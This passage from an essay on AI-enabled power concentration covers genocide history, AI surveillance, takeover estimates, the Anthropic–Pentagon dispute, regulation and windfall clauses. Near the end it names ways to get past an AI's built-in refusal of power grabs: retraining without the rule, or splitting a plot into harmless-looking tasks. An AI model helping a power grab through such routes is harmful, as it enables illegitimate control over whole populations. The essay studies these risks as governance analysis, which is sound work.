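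The need for labour has delayed killing but not reliably prevented it, and robots could remove that need. The Germans kept the Łódź ghetto until August 1944, longer than any other large ghetto in Poland, mainly because its workshops supplied their army. But in November 1943 they killed about 42,000 Jewish forced labourers around Lublin in two days, even though German industry was short of workers.

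Critch and Tsimerman apply similar reasoning to relations between countries. A state whose machines mine, farm and fight also needs fewer trading partners, so it can treat other countries as expendable. A 2003 study by the political scientist Barbara Harff offers some support for this. She found that civil wars and regime collapses were more likely to lead to genocide or political mass murder in countries that traded little. But low trade may only be a sign of a hostile and isolated government, in which case more trade would not have helped.

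Armies have ended several campaigns of mass killing. Vietnam invaded Cambodia and drove the Khmer Rouge from power in January 1979. In Rwanda, the UN withdrew most of its peacekeepers soon after the killing began, and the killing stopped only when a Tutsi-led rebel army defeated the government. If a winner's lead were large enough to rule out both invasion and rebellion, its victims could not hope to be rescued by either.

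AI can already help a government identify people. Replacing perpetrators and workers would take capable robots in very large numbers, which no country has.

### Registers, identity cards and radio

The Netherlands had one of the most thorough population registers in Europe when Germany invaded in 1940. In 1941 the occupiers ordered Jews to register separately, and nearly all did. Dutch identity cards were also unusually hard to forge. The table gives approximate death rates for Jews in four occupied countries.

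| Country | Who governed | Share of Jews killed |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | German civilian administration | 75% |
| Belgium | German military administration | 40% |
| France | German military and the French government at Vichy | 25% |
| Denmark | Danish government under German supervision until August 1943 | under 2% |

The registers probably explain part of the Dutch death rate, because they made it hard to live under a false name. But Jews in Belgium and France had to register too. The Netherlands was also far from any neutral country, and committed Nazis ran its administration. The sociologist Marnix Croes has shown that survival rates varied widely between Dutch municipalities, although they all kept the same kind of register. In March 1943 the Dutch resistance attacked Amsterdam's registry and destroyed about 15 per cent of its records, but by then the Germans had deported tens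 of thousands of people.

AI can guess someone's ethnicity from a face, a name or an accent, even if officials never recorded it, so a government may not need a register of people's ethnicity. In 2019 the New York Times reported that police in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, had used face recognition 500,000 times in a month to check whether people were Uyghurs. Many such guesses would be wrong, but that might not deter a government set on genocide.

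Rwandan identity cards recorded whether the holder was Hutu, Tutsi or Twa, a practice that began under Belgian rule. Militias checked the cards at roadblocks. The cards mattered mainly for identifying strangers, since villagers already knew which of their neighbours were Tutsi.

The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated how much the radio station RTLM contributed to the Rwandan genocide by urging its listeners to attack Tutsi. Rwanda is hilly, so some villages could receive the station while similar villages nearby could not. He compared them and attributed about 10 per cent of the violence, or some 51,000 perpetrators, to the broadcasts. Much of the effect on militia violence was indirect, as violence spread from villages with reception to their neighbours. He measured violence by the number of people local courts later prosecuted, which is imperfect because some of the accused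 were innocent and some of the guilty escaped prosecution.

Straus interviewed convicted perpetrators and concluded that face-to-face pressure from other men mattered more than radio. The two findings are compatible, because if radio accounted for 10 per cent of the violence, other causes accounted for most of it. AI could tailor propaganda to each listener, but the experiments on political persuasion suggest that tailoring would add little. Those results may not apply to recruiting killers, which nobody can ethically test.

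### Facebook in Myanmar

RTLM broadcast the same programme to everyone, whereas Facebook's software selected what each user saw. In 2018 a UN fact-finding mission called Facebook a "useful instrument" for people spreading hatred in Myanmar, where it was effectively the internet for most users. The mission also described the company's response as slow and ineffective. Facebook admitted that year that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence.

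Amnesty International went further in 2022, arguing that Facebook's ranking software, which favoured posts likely to hold attention, had promoted hatred of the Rohingya, and that the company had substantially contributed to the abuses against them. Neither investigation estimated how much violence the ranking caused. The ICJ found that the military had organised a network of Facebook accounts to portray the Rohingya as a threat, and counted this as evidence of intent. It rejected a separate claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited private individuals to commit genocide.

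Facebook was trying to keep people on its site, not to harm the Rohingya. A winner who wanted to turn a population against a minority could adjust such software to do so, and no competitor would show people anything different.

### The dispute over Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, a police platform helped officials choose Uyghurs to detain, but the accusation of genocide rests mostly on efforts to prevent births. Official figures show that the region's birth rate fell by nearly half between 2017 and 2019, while the authorities enforced birth limits much more strictly. The Associated Press reported in 2020 that having too many children was the most common reason for detention in one leaked detainee list from Karakax county.

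The US government declared in January 2021 that China was committing genocide and crimes against humanity, and the next administration agreed. However, *Foreign Policy* reported that State Department lawyers had doubted there was enough evidence of genocide. In December 2021 the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial panel in London led by the British lawyer Geoffrey Nice, found that China had committed genocide by preventing births, but it found no evidence of mass killing. In August 2022 the UN human rights office said that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity, but it reached no conclusion on genocide.

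China calls the accusation a lie. It says it applies the same family-planning rules to every ethnic group and that births fell because of economic development, later marriage and the defeat of religious extremism. It also points out that the Uyghur population grew by 25 per cent between 2010 and 2018. That growth is weak evidence against the charge, because most of that period came before the sharp fall in births.

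The evidence for crimes against humanity is much stronger than the evidence for genocide. To prove genocide, an accuser would have to show that officials wanted to destroy at least part of the Uyghur population, not only to control it. The Myanmar ruling makes this somewhat easier, since the judges counted measures to prevent births among Myanmar's genocidal acts and accepted that an intent to destroy can exist alongside other aims. But they also had evidence of thousands of killings. China does not accept the ICJ's jurisdiction over disputes under the Convention, so the court is unlikely ever to rule on Xinjiang.

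### The dispute over Gaza

At least 73,407 Palestinians had died in Gaza by August 2026, according to a dossier South Africa sent to the ICJ, quoted in Daily Maverick's *Gaza genocide* (2026). The figure does not separate fighters from civilians. The war began after a Hamas-led attack on southern Israel killed about 1,200 people on 7 October 2023.

In April 2024 two Israeli news outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Their sources were six Israeli intelligence officers. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. At that rate, about 3,700 of the names would have been mistakes. Two said that early in the war the army had accepted the deaths of 15 or 20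 civilians for each junior militant.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to verify every target independently. Even if the officers' account is right, Lavender is not strong evidence of genocide, because it marked people as suspected fighters and not simply for being Palestinian. The number of civilian deaths that people in the army chose to accept has more bearing on intent.

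A commission of inquiry set up by the UN Human Rights Council concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed four of the five acts listed in the Genocide Convention, with intent to destroy the Palestinians in Gaza. The largest professional association of genocide scholars has also accused Israel of genocide, according to The New Indian Express' *Germany fights Gaza genocide claims at the top UN court*. Amnesty International's *South Africa ICJ Submission Must Spur States to Press Israel* says the genocide has continued since the ceasefire of October 2025, despite some improvement in humanitarian conditions.

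Israel called the commission's report distorted and false. It told the ICJ in a March filing that its campaign had targeted Hamas and other terrorist groups, according to JNS's *World Court rules Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya*.

The ICJ has three times ordered Israel to protect Palestinians while South Africa's case continues, but it has not ruled on whether Israel committed genocide. Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) gives the remaining deadlines as 22 November 2027 for South Africa's reply and 22 May 2029 for Israel's. Hearings are unlikely before late 2029.

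Mann (2026), in *After Myanmar*, thinks the November ruling makes the legal case against Israel considerably stronger but may make the judges more cautious in deciding it. After that ruling, Israel cannot win merely by showing that it had a military aim, though it can still win if fighting Hamas is a reasonable explanation for its conduct as a whole.

### Would a winner have a reason?

Rwanda is a good reason to doubt that a lack of technology is what usually prevents genocide. The perpetrators had little technology beyond radios and identity cards, and better technology would hardly have helped them, because so many people were willing to take part. AI would matter more in a country where most people would refuse to take part. It would allow a leader with little support to commit genocide, which has so far required a movement or a state full of helpers.

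Few leaders want to destroy a group, however. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* rates the plausibility of a world takeover by a totalitarian regime as low, partly because such regimes are rare, though the ratings are based on intuition. Harff's study suggests that the motive is less rare in a crisis. Of 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, 35 (28 per cent) led to genocide or political mass murder. That count includes the killing of political groups, which the Convention leaves out. Because the study covers countries already in crisis, it provides little evidence about a company that wins by selling better software, but more about a faction that uses AI to seize a state during a war.

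A winner whom nobody could threaten would also lack the most common motive for mass killing, fear, unless it imagined a threat. The political scientist Benjamin Valentino argues that leaders usually turn to mass killing when they think it is the best way to deal with a threat. Rwanda's government was fighting Tutsi-led rebels, and Myanmar's operations began on the day of an insurgent attack. The Nazis believed they were fighting a Jewish conspiracy, although Germany's Jews were a small minority with no army. A winner would still have rivals to fear at first.

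Some perpetrators of genocide wanted their victims' land and had little to fear from them. California's Native American population fell from about 150,000 to about 30,000 between 1846 and 1873, mostly through disease, hunger and killing, as settlers took over the territory. A winner whose factories kept doubling would also want land and minerals, and it would not need the labor of the people living there, who could not resist. It could pay them to move at almost no cost, so it would destroy them only if it hated them or did not care about them at all.

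## Whether anyone could stop the winner

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), written by the pseudonymous nonplus for Forethought's newsletter, estimates how often every obstacle to a winner would fail. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what the people in charge of it want. Someone who gave those two conditions together a 50 per cent chance would put the overall chance at about 12 per cent.

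The estimate does not depend on what the group would do with its power, so it would include a kindly committee of 20 but not a cruel ruling party with 100 people at the top.

Most of the risk involves a head of government. One of the two largest risks is that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Its ruler already controls the courts and the police, so the main obstacle is other countries' lead. China, the most likely candidate, is months behind the United States and has far fewer chips.

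In the other, the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. Each could remove the other's main obstacle. The company could supply AI to do work that soldiers and officials might refuse, and the government could protect the company from regulators.

Routes in which a company leader acts without a head of government add up to only about 8 per cent. The main reason nonplus gives is that the company's own government could notice its growing power and step in.

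These numbers are mostly judgement, since they combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Another post, *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, gives stable autocracy a more than 50 per cent chance as the default outcome. The two posts define the outcome differently, but the gap is still large. *We’re all going to die?*, a political scientist's essay on forecasts of human extinction, points out that such percentages express personal confidence, unlike the odds of a lottery, because there are no past cases to count. The same applies to these estimates. The ranking of the routes deserves more trust than the 23 per cent, since it depends partly on the fact that governments have armies and AI companies don't.

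### A government against an AI company

The US government has already tried to discipline a leading AI company. Anthropic's contract terms barred the Pentagon from using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance, and the company refused to relax them. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by labeling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which keeps its products out of military work.

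Hegseth issued the two designations under different laws, and the courts have ruled differently on them. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. According to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), she also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

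The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The Pentagon and Anthropic had also argued over whether their contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation then under way overseas. The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would redesign Claude to block work the Pentagon thought it had paid for, according to Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). They wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks.

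Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's honest and open enforcement of its restrictions as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The case is fairly reassuring for anyone who fears rule by a company. The government acted within weeks of the public quarrel, and Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. But Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was still about 12 times what it had been a year earlier.

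The case is worrying for anyone who fears that a head of government could use AI to seize power. If a president needs an AI company's help to do that, the company's refusal is one obstacle, but here the government punished a company for refusing to allow mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A refusal also achieves little if a competitor will accept the work. Judge Lin did limit the punishment by stopping the government from cutting Anthropic off from government contractors' other business.

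The government could ban Claude without much harm to itself because other companies had models nearly as good. If one company were years ahead, a ban would leave the army and the country's cyber defences with much worse AI. The company could then threaten to withdraw its services, and the government might give way.

In *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, a Bloomberg column translated into Bulgarian, Gautam Mukunda compares AI companies with the British East India Company. The company collected taxes, ran courts and had an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's. It raised taxes in Bengal during the famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed at least a million people. In the 1770s nearly a quarter of the members of the House of Commons owned its shares or took its money. Parliament began supervising the company in 1773, but Britain took over its lands and army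 only after the Indian rebellion of 1857.

So the state won in the end, about a century after the company began to conquer territory. The company ruled people far from London who had no vote there, and British politicians profited from the company. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar loop with AI, in which companies use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and the resulting policies make them richer. Mukunda reports that AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on a single Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat. They backed different candidates, which limited how much influence any one of them had, but a single winner would have no such opposition.

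### Antitrust law, European bans and American bills

Dean Ball's *These Parchment Barriers* takes its title from James Madison, who doubted in 1788 that written limits alone could restrain people who wanted more power. A law can restrain the winner of an AI race only if someone can enforce it in time.

Antitrust law is poorly suited to stopping the winner of an AI race. In the United States, a company may have a monopoly if it won it by making a better product. It breaks the law when it gains or keeps the monopoly by shutting out competitors. A company that won the race just by having the best AI would have done nothing illegal.

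Antitrust cases are also slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search engine in October 2020, won in August 2024 and got a decision on remedies in September 2025. The judge chose fairly mild remedies, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with Google. A company that doubled in size every year would be about 30 times as large by the end of a five-year case. Courts can issue temporary orders sooner, and regulators can block a merger before it happens, but neither would stop a company from growing on its own.

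The European Union's AI Act deals more directly with social control. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI that rates people on their behaviour or character (social scoring) if the rating leads to unjustified treatment or to penalties in an unrelated part of life. It also bans AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone. Since August 2025, companies that break these bans have been liable to fines of up to 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or €35 million if that is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, 7 per cent of a year's turnover would be nearly $5 billion.

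The bans are narrower than they sound. Police may still use software that predicts where crimes will happen, like the program in Plainfield, New Jersey, and AI that helps assess a suspect whom other evidence already links to a crime. A blacklist like that of China's Supreme People's Court might not be covered at all, because it doesn't need AI.

The Act also exempts AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. A secret service that used AI to watch the whole population could claim that exemption. Human rights law would still apply, but the courts would have to enforce it against the part of the state best able to hide its actions.

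On 4 December 2026, the US Congress had before it three major proposals for regulating the most capable AI, according to the news site Transformer, and none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

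Requiring approval before release would not restrain a company that kept its best model for itself. The SAFE AI Act is the most relevant of the three to a secret lead, because evaluators inside the company could at least see such a model. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, AI could complete tasks 32 times as long by then.

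These proposals would be more useful against a company than against a president, because the Commerce Department answers to the president. A president working with an AI company could have the regulator approve that company's models and block its competitors' models. Congress could reduce this danger by making the regulator independent or requiring it to send its findings to the courts and both parties in Congress.

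Democrats will take control of Congress next year and say AI's rapid growth demands action, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026). To pass a law, they would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Some members want to stop the race altogether. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari demanded a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. A ban that worked would prevent anyone from winning, but an American ban alone could let another country take the lead.

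The White House has preferred to rely on promises from AI companies. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards. The commitment names no public authority to receive reports or punish a company that breaks it.

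### Promises by AI companies

A company may agree to give up part of an enormous profit while it still thinks that profit unlikely. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, therefore proposes that AI companies sign a binding promise to share any extreme profits with humanity. Suppose a company promises half of any annual profit above 1 per cent of world output. It would owe nothing today, but if its profit reached 3 per cent of world output, it would owe 1 per cent of world output, or more than $1 trillion a year. That is over six times what the main donor countries gave in foreign aid in 2025.

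A tax could do the same, but a very rich company or person can fight a tax. In *Taxing oligarchs is not enough* (The Jakarta Post, 2026), the economist Mariana Mazzucato recounts how Californians rejected a one-time tax of 5 per cent on billionaires in November after its opponents spent $378 million. That sum is about two days of Anthropic's revenue. The voters might have rejected the tax anyway. Mazzucato advises changing the rules that create such fortunes instead of relying on taxing them later, and she complains that the public paid for much of the early research behind AI but owns no share of the profits.

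OpenAI once had something close to a windfall clause. From 2019 it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, and any profits above its limits on returns would go to the nonprofit that controlled it. In 2025 it abolished the limits and gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26 per cent. If profits became enormous, the nonprofit would now receive roughly a quarter of them, instead of nearly all. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have sued to stop the change, and they used that power to win some conditions, but they let the company drop the limits years before any windfall.

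Charters have a similar weakness. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" and said the company's main duty was to humanity. The nonprofit's board was supposed to enforce this. When the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

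The board had the legal power, but the staff had more power in practice because the company was worth little without them. In another dispute, the staff might have used that power against the chief executive. They will have less of it as AI takes over more of their work.

Anthropic has tried to build a limit into the AI itself. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to describe how the model should behave, says Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even Anthropic. The reasoning, which resembles Hume's, is that an AI doing the work of soldiers and officials should be able to refuse as they could. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by fair means such as elections or by fraud and force, whether courts and the press can still hold that person to account, and how much the effort relies on secrecy.

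This rule could stop an official with only ordinary access to Claude, but it would be much weaker against whoever controls the training. That person or group could train a version without the rule, and outsiders might not find out. The constitution does not fully cover some models that Anthropic trains for special purposes. A plotter could also divide the plan into small tasks that each look harmless.

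Copies of one model are also a weaker safeguard than the same number of people. If each of 1,000 officers has a 1 per cent chance of refusing an order, and they decide independently, about ten will refuse. A thousand copies of the same AI will probably all make the same decision. If they all refuse, the coup fails, but an argument that persuades one copy to obey will probably persuade the rest.

Rules of this kind can also hamper legitimate governments. An elected government may have to use emergency powers in a real war, and an AI that mistook this for a coup might stop working at the worst moment. The judges who ruled against Anthropic had a similar worry. Their decision makes it easier for the Pentagon to avoid models whose makers insist on restrictions, so these rules may be missing from the military systems where they would matter most.

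Dario Amodei said in February that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, but that he wouldn't do this now because legislatures are so slow. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* says that companies currently decide whether to ask the public about the rules and what to do with the response. About 1,000 Americans once helped revise Claude's constitution, but they could not make Anthropic accept their changes.

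### Sharing power before anyone wins

Madison's remedy was to give each branch of government the means to resist the others. Rose Hadshar of Forethought applies this to AI in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, suggesting that several branches should have access to the best systems. If a president's AI can draft a thousand orders in a day, a court needs AI to read them. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups also argues that several institutions should be able to prevent one. To keep its access to AI during a dispute, a court or legislature would need a contract that neither the president nor the AI company could cancel.

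Open-weight models would spread power much more widely, since nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. They would also help criminals. If 100 million people could freely use a model that could help design a biological weapon, and one in ten million of them wanted to kill as many people as possible, ten such people would have its help. Even with open weights, someone with a million times as many chips could do far more with the same model.

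The economist Kaushik Basu argues in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?* that atomic bombs were used in war only while the United States had a monopoly on them, and that restraint took hold only after other countries had the bomb. He thinks the same may be true of AI. But the United States also refrained from using the bomb for the last four years of its monopoly. The comparison also works best for a few states that can deter one another, and it gives little reason to expect restraint from millions of users, many of whom nobody could identify after an attack.

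A joint international project would keep the most dangerous AI out of private hands without giving it to one country. In September CBS asked Amodei whether he would hand his technology over to the government. He said he might accept oversight by "the right combination of governments", because a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could. He added that arranging this would take years.

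Such a project would have to choose how easily its members could block each other. Suppose five governments each have a veto and decide independently. If each has a 30 per cent chance of agreeing to an abusive use, all five will agree about 0.2 per cent of the time. But if each has a 90 per cent chance of approving a good use, all five will approve it 59 per cent of the time. Majority voting would allow more good uses but also make abuse easier. A joint project far ahead of everyone else would also be an attractive target, since anyone who captured it would win the race at once.

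Robert Trager, who studies international AI governance at Oxford, sees little hope at present of a binding US-China treaty on the pace of AI development. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), a Greek version of his *Foreign Affairs* article, he proposes an international body to set standards for AI, partly modelled on those for global finance. Such a body would be easier to agree on than shared ownership, but if it only set standards, it could not take a system away from a winner who ignored them.

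The US and China have so far agreed on very little. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. In its account of the meeting, China said the two countries should keep AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this.

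Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact". Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that the proposed compact would ensure that people can intervene when an AI departs from its goals, require developers to report risks and incidents, let independent experts evaluate models, and promote beneficial uses while limiting misuse. Prime Minister Andy Burnham summed up its aim on 30 November as "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI*.

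Both that sentence and China's are about AI that escapes human control, and they don't settle which humans should have that control, so a dictator with perfectly obedient AI would satisfy both. Of the British proposals, independent evaluation and reporting would do the most to reveal a winner early, provided they covered models that companies and governments keep for themselves.

States might still try to deter or sabotage a leader that refused to share power, which would risk war. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a gentler plan from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to offer China a deal once it is clear that the Americans will win. China would accept limits on its AI, and the United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. By then, China could no longer punish the United States for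 breaking the promise. Today, while its models are about seven months behind, China could still demand inspections and a share of the chips in exchange for its cooperation.
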